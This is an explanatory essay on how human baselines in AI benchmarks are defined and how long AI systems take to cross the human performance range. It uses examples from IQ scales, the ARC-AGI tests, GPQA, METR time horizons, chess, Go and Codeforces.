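Researchers, programmers and Grammy nominees have been through years of selection and training, but the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) tests samples of the general population. For its 2023 Survey of Adult Skills, 160,000 people took tests of literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving. They represented 673 million people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies, according to a presentation by Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills.

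The survey divides scores into six levels for literacy and numeracy and five for problem solving (OECD, *How many adults have low skills and why does it matter*). Adults who score at Level 1 or below are considered low-skilled. On average across OECD countries, 18% of adults lacked even basic proficiency in any of the three subjects (OECD, *Do Adults Have the Skills They Need to Thrive*). These adults have trouble reading simple texts or doing basic arithmetic. The share ranges from 7% in Japan to 44% in Chile (OECD, *Survey of Adult Skills 2023*, 2024). In the highest-scoring countries, more people can evaluate long texts and understand hidden meanings.

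The range of ability therefore extends much lower than studies of professionals suggest. A machine that reliably understands a page of plain text reads better than many adults, even if it is far less capable than a competent translator.

### The problem of units

A modern IQ score only records rank, and the scale's average of 100 and standard deviation of 15 are conventions. Wechsler's ratio of 2.30 for IQ therefore does not show that people near the top have more than twice the intelligence of people near the bottom. On the modern scale, the second and 999th people in a thousand score about 57 and 143, a ratio of 2.5. With an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would score 212 and 788, a ratio of 3.7. With an average of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 15, the ratio would be 1.09.

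Temperature has the same problem, since zero degrees Celsius doesn't mean something has no heat. The ratio of 37.4° to 36.0° is 1.04 in Celsius, but about 1.005 in kelvins, which start from absolute zero. Nobody knows where the absolute zero of intelligence would be. Elo ratings also lack a natural zero, so a chess player rated 2,000 isn't twice as good as one rated 1,000.

Wechsler treated mental capacity as something like the volume of air a person's lungs can hold. Turkheimer, in *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, disagrees and considers this treatment a turning point in the history of IQ testing. One person's lungs can hold twice as much air as another's, but that doesn't give "twice as intelligent" a meaning.

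Measures with a natural zero, such as errors or hours, still leave a choice. Suppose a contract has forty clauses, and Ana has a 98% chance of translating each clause correctly while Ben has a 90% chance, with errors in different clauses independent.

| Unit | Ana | Ben | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses correct, out of 100 | 98 | 90 | 1.1 to 1 |
| Clauses with errors, out of 100 | 2 | 10 | 5 to 1 |
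| Contracts with no errors at all, out of 100 | 45 | 1.5 | 30 to 1 |

All three ratios describe the same two people doing the same work. A client who plans to have every clause checked will care mostly about the number of errors, because each one takes time to fix, while a client who plans to sign the contract without checking it will care about the last row. Which ratio counts as the real difference in ability depends on what the client wants the translation for.

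But changing the unit doesn't change who is better or how many years a machine takes to get from Ben's level to Ana's. So for forecasting, time is a more useful measure of the human range than a ratio of scores.

### Why people differ

Inherited differences account for some of the spread. Identical twins tend to have more similar IQs than fraternal twins do. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* explains that such differences would persist even if evolution strongly favoured intelligence, because each generation acquires new harmful mutations and natural selection takes time to remove them. A population therefore always includes people with different numbers of these mutations.

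If inheritance were the main cause of these differences, human level would be largely a property of brains, and it would change slowly. But we could still infer little from the spread about how hard it is to build a better mind. AI Impacts points out that breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, which doesn't show that the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. People can differ widely in ability even though their brains are very similar in design. Their bodies are also very similar in design, and the fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones.

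The importance of inheritance also depends on how much else varies. If every child in a country had the same schooling, schooling would explain none of the differences in ability, and inheritance would explain a larger share of them. So even a good estimate for one country may not apply to another, or to the same country a century later.

Years of learning must explain much of why people differ in skills that have to be taught. Many adults who can't translate a Portuguese contract could have learned to if they had grown up in Lisbon and studied English and law. Stephenson took this view of high achievement in general. He thought becoming a mathematician or physicist was "not beyond the capacities of most persons" with sound training and good intelligence.

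The gap between Japan and Chile in the OECD survey is also easier to explain by schooling and other social conditions than by inheritance. Training may even help explain the differences among the twelve programmers. Prechelt suggests that programmers in the 1960s had more varied educations than the computer science students in most later experiments, which could be one reason their times varied more.

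If people differ in ability mainly because of what they have learned, "human level" depends on the society and the period. The median adult in 1500 could not read, despite having much the same brain as the median adult today. The same machine could then meet the threshold in one country but not in another.

Small advantages can also multiply across the steps of a task. According to Zener, Shockley inferred from the shape of the publication curves that a researcher's productivity is the product of several nearly independent factors. Suppose that producing a paper takes eight steps, such as choosing a problem, designing an experiment and writing up the results. One researcher is 25% better than average at each step, and another is 25% worse. The first is ahead by only about 1.7 to 1 at each step. Over all eight, the first produces $1.25^8$, or about 6 times the average, and the second produces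 $0.75^8$, or about a tenth of it, so the first produces about 60 times as much as the second.

This shows how Wechsler's narrow ranges and Shockley's wide one could describe the same people, but the explanation requires a fairly large number of steps. With only two steps, the ratio in the example would be 2.8 to 1. Commenters discussing *How much does performance differ between people* argued over whether multiplying just two factors, such as intelligence and effort, could explain why a few people produce so much.

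Joo and colleagues consider other reasons people's output might diverge. Early success can make later success easier, as when a hit song helps a musician get a better recording contract. Or some people may add to their total faster than others, year after year, which Joo and colleagues think best explains the exponential tails in most of their samples. They match each type of curve to a single cause, attributing log-normal curves to the effect of past success on later success. But Shockley's multiplied factors can produce log-normal curves without that effect, so the shape of a curve isn't enough to identify its cause.

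If small advantages multiply, the human level at a job depends on how the job is organized as well as on brains and training. A research group could give each of the eight steps to whoever does it best, and people who produce little alone might produce a great deal together. A machine that matched the typical lone researcher could still be far less productive than the typical member of a well-run laboratory.

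## How the human score in an AI test is chosen

Because people differ so widely, a tester can change what counts as human level just by testing different people or summarizing their scores differently. Suppose a company gives a 100-question translation exam to eleven people. Eight are bilingual office staff, who score 22, 30, 35, 41, 48, 52, 55 and 60. The other three are certified translators, who score 74, 80 and 92. For 99 of the questions, at least one person answers correctly. An AI scores 82 on the same exam.

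| Human baseline | Score | The AI, with 82, is |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the panel | 52 | Above human level |
| Average of the certified translators | 82 | At human level |
| Best of the panel | 92 | Below human level |
| Questions that at least one person got right | 99 | Further below human level |

Each row describes the same panel accurately, although the 99 isn't any person's score. The result also depends on who takes the test. If a colleague who scores 77 had taken the best translator's place, the expert average would have been 77 and the best score 80, and the AI would have beaten everyone on the panel.

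### Three older benchmarks

Programs in ImageNet's annual contest had five guesses to identify the main object in a photograph from 1,000 categories. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2015), Olga Russakovsky and colleagues reported a human error rate of 5.1%. That figure came from one person, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. A second person, who practised on 100 images and labelled 258, got 12% wrong. GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 contest, got 6.8% of the first person's images wrong, so it did worse than that person but would probably have done better than the second.

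In February 2015, researchers at Microsoft announced an error rate of 4.9% and said they had surpassed human-level performance. If the second person had been the baseline, the winner of the 2013 contest, with an error rate of 11.7%, would already have beaten it. Many of the first person's mistakes also had little to do with eyesight. More than a third came from confusing similar categories, such as breeds of dog, and about a quarter from not realizing that the right category was on the list. Someone who knew dog breeds well and remembered the list better might have set a harder baseline. Programs have since cut the error rate to around 1%.

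The MATH benchmark, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2021, has 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. People often quote two human scores for it: 40% for a computer science doctoral student who didn't especially like mathematics, and 90% for a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both had an hour to do 20 problems by hand, and the medallist missed two because of arithmetic errors. Four other university students scored 65%, 70%, 75% and 90%, so the median of all six was 72.5%. An AI that scored 60% would be above or below human level depending on which of these scores was used. The choice no longer matters much for MATH, since OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% in 2024 and developers have moved on to harder problems.

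In 2023, David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They wanted questions that people couldn't answer just by searching the web. Experts who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled non-experts, who had similar training in other fields, could use the web and spent over half an hour on a typical question, but they got 34%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

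Even the expert score has several values. The 65% rises to 74% if one excuses clear mistakes that the experts recognized in hindsight. On GPQA Diamond, the subset of 198 questions that AI companies usually report, the original experts got about 81%. But Rein and colleagues chose those questions partly because the experts had agreed on the answers and most non-experts had failed, which raises the experts' score and lowers the non-experts' to about 22%, worse than guessing. When OpenAI gave Diamond to newly recruited experts with doctorates in 2024, they got about 70%. The best AI models passed 90% on Diamond in late 2025.

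### When a panel scores 100%

François Chollet introduced the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how well a system solves unfamiliar problems. A test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or specialist knowledge, and Chollet intended them to be easy for people and hard for machines.

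*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the first version's private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and that between them they solved every puzzle. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) reports a much lower figure for 1,729 people who tried the public puzzles on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Most people received five puzzles and had three attempts at each. On the harder of the two public sets, they solved an average of 64%, or 48% if only the first attempt counts. A third of the people solved every puzzle they tried, and a sixth solved none.

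About ten people tried each of these harder puzzles, and 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person. So the same experiment gives a human score of 64% for an average person and nearly 99% for people collectively. The average may somewhat understate the workers' ability, because they earned $10 for about half an hour almost regardless of how well they did. A quarter of those on the harder set dropped out. LeGris and colleagues calculated that the average would be 56% if the dropouts had failed all their remaining puzzles and 69% if they had solved them.

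In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 88% on a comparable private set. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that the model had passed the nominal human baseline, although 88% is ten points below the score of the better of the first two testers.

For the second version, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, collected its own human data by bringing over 400 members of the public to a study in San Diego. Each person worked alone at a computer for 90 minutes and earned $115 to $150, plus $5 for each puzzle solved. Chollet and colleagues counted 13,405 attempts, of which 62% succeeded. They kept a puzzle for the evaluation sets only if at least two people had solved it, or part of it, within two tries. The success rate on the puzzles they kept was 66%.

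The foundation's leaderboard nevertheless gave the human panel a score of 100%, because every puzzle had been solved by at least two people. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that readers will take this for an individual's score, as the 98% for the first version was. In the set used to rank AI models, nine or ten people tried each puzzle and about 4.8 solved it on average, so the post puts the average person's score at 53% or lower. Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* puts it at 60%.

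A panel can easily score 100% when its members average 53%. If nine people each have an independent 53% chance of solving a puzzle, at least two of them will solve it 98.8% of the time. The foundation then discards the few puzzles that fewer than two people solved. But the chance that any one of these people would solve all 120 puzzles in the set is practically zero. A fair comparison with the panel would pool the answers of about ten different AIs and give them credit whenever at least two were right.

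The two-person rule also lets in some puzzles that hardly anyone can solve. If only one person in nine could solve a puzzle, a group of nine would still include two or more solvers about 26% of the time. According to the post, several hundred of the puzzles the foundation tested didn't have two solvers, so some equally hard ones probably got through by luck. The post also describes a flaw in the payments. People had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each solution, so they could make more money by skipping difficult puzzles, and the average may underestimate what they could do if they persisted.

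AI systems now score well above the average person on this test, though still below 100%. An open model running on four graphics cards with no internet connection reached 87% on the test's public leaderboard (Frieder, 2026, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*). The winner of the 2026 competition scored 91.25% on the private puzzles (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

### Counting moves against people

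ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid puzzles with 135 small games. Players get no instructions, so they have to discover how each game works and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes tests on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, with one attempt each. The foundation kept only games that at least two people finished, and it excluded sessions in which people raced through with little effort.

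The foundation uses the same reasoning as before to say that people can solve 100% of the games. But ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, and they add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who played one game finished it, while only two of the fourteen who played another did. The public games are also easier than the private ones that the foundation uses to rank AI models.

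ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions a player needs, as well as how many levels the player completes. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the AI needs $a$, its score for that level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

up to a maximum of 115%. With a baseline of 20 actions, an AI that takes 25 scores 64%, one that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 4%. Squaring the ratio makes the penalty for wasted moves much steeper. Time spent thinking between moves doesn't count.

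Later levels also count more. In a game with five levels, the fifth counts five times as much as the first, so an AI that completes only the first four can score at most 67%. The score for a whole game can't exceed 100%, however efficiently the AI plays.

The baseline is the median number of actions among only the people who completed the level. When two players share the middle, the one who took more actions sets the baseline. If four out of ten players complete a level, the third-best sets the baseline, so this "median human" did better than seven of the ten people who tried. The foundation used the second-best player until April 2026, when it switched to the median because a single lucky choice early in a level could make the baseline unreasonably hard to match.

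An average person would score well below 100% under these rules. A forum commenter, momom2, estimated the average at 40–80% from the published graphs and accused the foundation of choosing a measure that guaranteed high human scores. The public results make the upper part of that range unlikely. Five of the public games had ten players each. Even if these players had matched the baseline on every level they completed, they would have averaged only 67% because of the levels they didn't reach. Many of them used more moves than the baseline, so their actual average must have been lower.

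In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the 55 games it reserves for commercial models. Six months earlier, the best model had scored 0.5%. In the standard setup, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and it scored 62.7%. In the other setup, software preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed older parts of long sessions. Astra then scored 99.9%, the figure OpenAI used in its launch announcement.

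A score of 62.7% is far below human level on the foundation's scale, but an average member of the San Francisco panel would probably have scored no higher, given the ceiling of 67% on five of the easier games. Astra, at its highest effort setting and with its reasoning preserved, used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected machines to need many more moves than people, even when they could finish a game.

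The setup with preserved reasoning seems fairer for comparing models with people, because people can remember what they were thinking a move ago. The standard setup is more useful for comparing models with each other, because it treats every company's model alike. OpenAI had already complained about the standard setup in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes the same two changes for an earlier model. The gap persists in newer models. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% with its reasoning preserved and 70.3% without, while Claude Fable 5.2 leads the standard ranking at 81.2%.

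In a third setup, Astra could also write and run programs, and it built maze solvers and other tools for particular games. ARC Prize warns against comparing those results with its human data, because the people it tested didn't even have a scratch pad.

Astra passed the human baseline for moves, but it cost more per game than people did. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 a game, while the foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

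ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but repeats the warning it gave when it launched ARC-AGI-3, that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite endings, and the foundation says they don't represent the complexity of the real world. An AI could learn all of them more efficiently than most people and still be unable to manage a building project.

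### Measuring tasks in human hours

METR, a research organization that tests AI models, measures their abilities by how long the tasks they can do take people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues timed skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. They gave the same tasks to AI models and fitted a curve to each model's success rate, which fell on tasks that took people longer. A model's time horizon is the human working time at which its curve crosses 50%.

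A horizon of one hour means that a model succeeds at about half the tasks that take these people an hour. The model itself may finish such a task in five minutes. This measure has the advantage that it can keep rising after a percentage score would have reached 100, as long as METR can find longer tasks and people to do them.

The times still depend on whom METR counts. Kwa and colleagues set the length of a task by taking the geometric mean of the times of only the people who succeeded. If three people finish a task in one, two and four hours, and a fourth gives up, the task counts as two hours long. If the fourth person had persisted and finished after sixteen hours, it would count as about 3.4 hours. Leaving out people who struggle therefore makes tasks look shorter, and a model that can do them look less impressive.

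Unfamiliarity with a project has the opposite effect. Most of the people METR timed were good at the type of work but new to the particular task, like newly hired contractors. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's own maintainers on real problems from METR's software. The maintainers already knew where everything was and why it worked as it did.

A model's time horizon therefore depends heavily on whose times are used. If a model can do half the jobs that take a contractor an hour, and the contractor is 5 to 18 times slower than a maintainer, its horizon in maintainer time is about 3 to 12 minutes. In METR's small comparison, the models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times.

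The right group depends on the purpose. A company deciding whether to use AI instead of hiring a freelancer should compare the AI with the contractors. If it wants to replace an engineer who has looked after the same program for ten years, it should use the maintainers' times, and will conclude that the AI is much further from human level.

### What testers leave out

Readers can choose between baselines only if testers describe them. For a 2025 position paper, *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 studies with human baselines. They found that many studies used groups of people that were small or easy to recruit, and didn't make clear whom those people were supposed to represent. Researchers also often didn't report how they had recruited and instructed people, or how uncertain the human score was. Wei and colleagues concluded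 that the usual methods weren't rigorous enough to support many claims of superhuman performance.

Wei and colleagues recommend that testers first decide which population they want to compare with AI, then recruit a large enough sample from it. People and models should get the same questions under comparable conditions, and testers should report the uncertainty in both scores. Wei and colleagues turned this advice into a checklist.

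If the three certified translators in the translation exam were a random sample of their profession, the usual 95% confidence interval for the profession's average score would run from about 59 to the maximum of 100. The AI's 82 matched the average of the three, but the company would have little idea whether that score was above or below the profession's average. Using three hundred questions instead of one hundred wouldn't help much, because the uncertainty comes mostly from having only three translators.

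Vision tests have similar gaps. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked the reports for 101 vision benchmarks and found that only 49 gave a human baseline. Of those, one mentioned a time limit and one mentioned screen resolution. A score is hard to interpret without those details, because someone who glances at a small chart for five seconds may do much worse than someone who can enlarge it and study it for five minutes.

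Even when the details are available, one paper may use "human" for several kinds of people. *VISTA* (2026) tests an AI system on three benchmarks. For ARC-AGI-3, it compares the system with first-time players who completed the level. For another set of games, it uses the median of players from a pool of 106 people recruited online. For a set of visual puzzles, it uses 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree.

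Reporting standards have begun to cover how human scores are obtained. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which covers tests of AI's abilities in chemistry and biology, says developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers should also report any differences between the human test and the AI's. If they don't provide a human baseline, they should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical.

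A well-documented panel may still come from a small part of the world. The psychologist Jeffrey Arnett found in 2008 that 96% of the people studied in leading psychology journals came from Western industrialized countries, which had about 12% of the world's population. Americans alone made up 68%. The ARC Prize Foundation's two large panels both came from California. Its researchers recruited people from many occupations and found no clear link between occupation and performance on ARC-AGI-2, but we can't infer from this how people in other countries would do.

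For skills that depend on schooling, the test-takers' country matters, as the gap between Japan and Chile in the OECD's survey showed. It might matter less for ARC's games, which avoid words and numbers and rely on ideas that the designers think all people share, such as simple geometry. But even simple visual judgements can vary. *The Weirdest People in the World?*, a 2010 paper by Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan, discusses experiments with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. American students judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, while San foragers from the Kalahari were hardly fooled. We can't tell from panels in California whether ARC's games would be as easy for people elsewhere.

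## How quickly machines pass through the human range

Researchers can time how long machines take to get from one human score on a task to a higher one, such as from a beginner's to a champion's. If that takes forty years, employers and governments will live with roughly human-level machines for a generation, but if it takes a month, most people won't notice that machines were ever at human level.

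### Two pictures of the range

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* that the human range of intelligence is tiny. He wrote that it seems wide because we deal socially only with other people, so we picture a scale running from the "village idiot" to Einstein. Yudkowsky drew a much longer scale, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near its left-hand end. He argued that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, differ at most by minor genetic "engine tweaks", and would be indistinguishable to a chimpanzee. When he showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far off to the right.

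Nick Bostrom adopted the same picture. He wrote, in a line quoted on the site organism.earth, that a dumb and a clever person have "nearly indistinguishable minds". In a TED talk quoted by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), he said that AI might reach the level of a mouse after many years of work, a chimpanzee after many more, and eventually the village idiot. But "a few moments later", it would be beyond the theoretical physicist Ed Witten. Bostrom compared AI to a train that rushes through Humanville station without stopping.

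The picture combines a claim about how much room there is above Einstein with a claim about how soon machines will get from the village idiot to Einstein. The first has no bearing on the second. Even if minds a million times better than Einstein's are possible, machines could still take thirty years to get from the village idiot's level to Einstein's.

AI Impacts argued that the human range is wide compared with the range below it. On most tasks, some people do hardly better than someone who did nothing, and others are spread between them and the world champion. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. This is limited evidence, because the spread of scores depends on how hard the questions are. An easy arithmetic test would put the same students close together near the top. Records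 of how long machines took to improve are better evidence.

The blogger Scott Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument "really convincing", but those records changed his mind. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), he tried to reconcile the argument with Grace's data on games, in which programs took decades to get from mediocre to brilliant. One possibility was that the human range really is immense. Alexander imagined a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that took five years to reach the chimpanzee's level and kept up the same pace would match the village idiot after twelve and a half years and Einstein after fifty.

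Alexander had only rough evidence for such a scale. In a sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzees have 275 to 500. He thought the largest and smallest human brains differed by about as much as the smallest human brain and a chimpanzee's, but his figures give a difference of 450 for the first pair and at least 550 for the second. He also tried a measure that adjusts brain size for body size, which gives mice 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. On this measure, the step from chimpanzee to human is larger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee if the scores are subtracted (5 against 2), but smaller if they are divided (a factor of 3 against 5).

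A wide human range would be only partly reassuring. Alexander pointed out that if evolution covered such a distance in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. He compared intelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding hydrogen.

### Why similar brains prove little

The view that human intelligence spans a narrow range rests heavily on the similarity of human brains. If Einstein's brain is nearly the same as the village idiot's, engineers who have matched the village idiot should need only a few tweaks to match Einstein. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, replied that the smartest people may have better copies of the same brain design rather than a better design.

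Her analogy is a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, although some go at hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. A rocket car that is slow because of a broken fuel tank already contains almost all the design work that a fast car needs, so an afternoon of tinkering may fix it. A car built from scratch lacks that design work. When it first reaches two miles an hour, it could still be two centuries of engineering behind the best car in the yard, even though its builder might expect it to catch up soon.

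Harmful mutations may make people differ in the same way. Suppose that each child has, on average, one new mutation that slightly impairs the brain, and that natural selection removes 1% of the existing ones in each generation. The average number per person then settles at about 100, where selection removes one for each that arrives. By chance, some people have more and others fewer, with about two thirds having between 90 and 110. This calculation doesn't depend on how hard it is to design a better brain, so people would differ in ability whether that was easy or almost impossible. Grace allowed that we could still learn something from the spread if the harm done by a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing an equally large improvement.

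A reader asked Grace whether computers might quickly become better copies of a single design. She answered that the leading AI is by definition the best anyone has managed to design, so it would be strange if a good design existed only in broken copies that were easy to fix. Her answer looks weaker now than it did in 2015, because developers have improved language models a great deal by training similar designs on more data with more computing power. But they have had to spend billions of dollars to do it, so these improvements weren't easy fixes.

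Alexander worried that mutations leave too much unexplained, since the difference between a mouse and an average person still seems far greater than the difference between that person and Einstein. The mutation argument removes one reason for expecting machines to cross the human range quickly, but it does not show that the range is wide.

### Crossing times and their starting points

AI Impacts has estimated crossing times for several tasks.

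| Task | Lower human mark | Upper human mark | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the highest human rating, 2006 | 49 years |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Top-ranked player, 2017 | Over 30 years |
| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | World champion, 1994 | About 38 years |
| StarCraft | New player, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 20 years |
| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease | Just below expert, 1996 | Expert, 2016 | 20 years |
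| Labelling ImageNet photographs | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 years |

All these figures depend on where the human range is taken to start and end. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measures the time from a program rated about 800 Elo, a beginner's level, to the program Rybka reaching 2902, above Garry Kasparov's 2851. The rating of 800 comes from a 1999 book that gives no source for it, and another chart shows a machine rated above 1000 by about 1950. AI Impacts had earlier estimated that programs took about forty years to go from 1300 to 2800. Ending the range at Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov also gives forty years, although a player can win a match without having the higher rating.

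Between 1957 and 2006, chess programs gained an average of about 43 Elo points a year. At that pace, crossing the human range would have taken about 31 years starting from an average player (1500), or about 15 years starting from professional level (around 2200). The time also depends on the type of computer. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, programs running on the ordinary computers of their day rose from a rating of 1631 in 1984 to above human level in 2005. By July 2020 the best program had a rating of 3558, a gain of about 47 points a year since 2006, so progress neither sped up nor slowed down noticeably when programs passed the best humans.

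Go programs took more than thirty years to get from beginner level to top human level, but only months to get from below professional level to beating a champion. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) found that programs were already better than beginners by 1987, and dated top human level to May 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. Alexander had once used Go as evidence that the human range is narrow, because no program had beaten a professional in a fair game as late as September 2015, and AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016.

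According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, an early program could easily beat novices by about 1956. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of cancer. Tinsley was far better than any other human player, so without him machines would probably have passed the top of the human range sooner.

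The dates for StarCraft, a military strategy video game, are less precise. Korzekwa (2020) takes 1998, the year the game came out, as the date when a program could beat a new player without cheating, based on private discussion with people who write such programs. The upper mark comes from the sequel, StarCraft II. In 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional at that game who had ranked about thirteenth in the year's championship circuit. Many observers complained that AlphaStar had won by controlling the game faster and more accurately than any human could, and Korzekwa (2019) mostly agreed in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. DeepMind later limited a version to 22 actions in five seconds and made it move the camera like a human player. Gamepressure's *AI Among Top StarCraft 2 Players* reports that this version outperformed 99.8% of players. By the standard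 used for chess, where the upper mark is the best human, AlphaStar had still not passed through the whole human range.

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Johnson (2018), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, compares programs with ophthalmologists. Most people couldn't read the images at all, so the crossing covers only a small part of the human range. Johnson gives the time as about ten years, but the dates, 1996 and 2016, are twenty years apart. The table applies Johnson's accuracy figures to 1,000 imaginary patients, 100 of whom have the disease.

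| | Sick patients detected, of 100 | False alarms, among 900 healthy patients |
|---|---|---|
| First algorithm, 1996 | 88 | 149 |
| Average ophthalmologist | 82 | 45 |
| Google's algorithm, 2016 | 98 | 59 |

The 1996 algorithm already detected more cases than the doctors did, so by that measure machines passed the experts in their first year. Google's algorithm at this setting was still slightly worse than the average ophthalmologist at avoiding false alarms, although its developers could make it raise fewer by letting it miss more cases.

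The upper mark also depends on which doctors set it. Health Data Management's *Clinician-AI combination is best in diagnosing diabetic retinopathy* describes a study in which an algorithm was significantly more accurate than general ophthalmologists and about as accurate as retina specialists. Conditions in a clinic can be worse than in a study. According to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, a system in Thailand matched specialists during real screening but rejected 8% to 39% of the images for poor quality.

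ImageNet had the shortest crossing in the table, partly because of how AI Impacts chose the untrained humans. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) tested five people, all either its own researchers or their friends. Their median accuracy was 81%, which the neural network AlexNet beat in 2012. The best of the five got 89%, which no contest winner beat until 2014. With that person as the lower mark, the crossing would have taken one year. AlexNet was also a sudden advance, which helped make the crossing short. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* equates it to three years of earlier progress measured by error rate, or six measured by the inverse of the error rate.

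For many tasks, there is no usable record of when AI entered the human range. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project that set out to time AI's progress through that range on more tasks, found that researchers often test programs only against experts. If the timing starts at an already high level of skill, the progress will look fast. On the quiz show Jeopardy!, for example, AI took two or three years to go from the level of a weaker champion to beating the best, but AI Impacts guessed that crossing the whole human range would have taken at least a decade.

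### Crossings since 2022

Recent systems have gone from ordinary to exceptional human performance in a few years or less. In competition programming, entrants write short programs to solve puzzles against the clock. In February 2022 DeepMind announced AlphaCode, which ranked near the middle of the field in contests on the website Codeforces. Three and a half years later, in September 2025, a group of OpenAI models solved all twelve problems set at the world finals for university students, where the best human team solved eleven.

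General-purpose models started later but improved faster. OpenAI measured a Codeforces rating of 808 for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, which put it ahead of about 11% of competitors. The company announced o3 in December 2024 and later reported a rating of 2,724, ahead of 99.8%. OpenAI's general models therefore crossed most of the human range in seven months, compared with three and a half years for AI as a whole. The few hundred best competitors were still ahead of o3.

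In mathematics, AI went from just below an olympiad gold medal to original research in about two years. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six hard problems for school students, worth 42 points in total. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28, one point short of gold, and needed up to three days for some solutions. A year later models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35, enough for gold, within the students' time limit, though some students scored higher. In 2026 AI solved problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve, with proofs like those that Genewein and colleagues list.

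Forecasting questions are harder to practise on, because nobody knows the answers when they are set. Researchers often grade forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gets 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI models with members of the public and with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025 it reported a score of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. Many models had overtaken the typical member of the public, who had been ahead of all of them a year earlier. The institute projected that models would match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a range of December 2025 to January 2028. If the central date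 is right, models will have gone from the level of ordinary people to that of the best forecasters in about two years.

### Faster progress or a narrower range

Machines seem to pass through the human range faster than they used to, but this could be because they improve faster or because people's abilities differ less on the newer tasks.

Comparing chess with competition programming can separate the width of the human range from the speed of progress, because Codeforces ratings work much like Elo ratings in chess. The gap between a chess beginner and the highest human rating is about 2,080 points, and the gap between GPT-4o and o3 on Codeforces is 1,916 points. Chess programs took 49 years to cover the first gap and OpenAI's models took seven months to cover the second, so progress was about 75 times as fast over a range almost as wide. The comparison is rough because the ratings come from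 different groups of players, but no plausible correction would account for a factor of 75.

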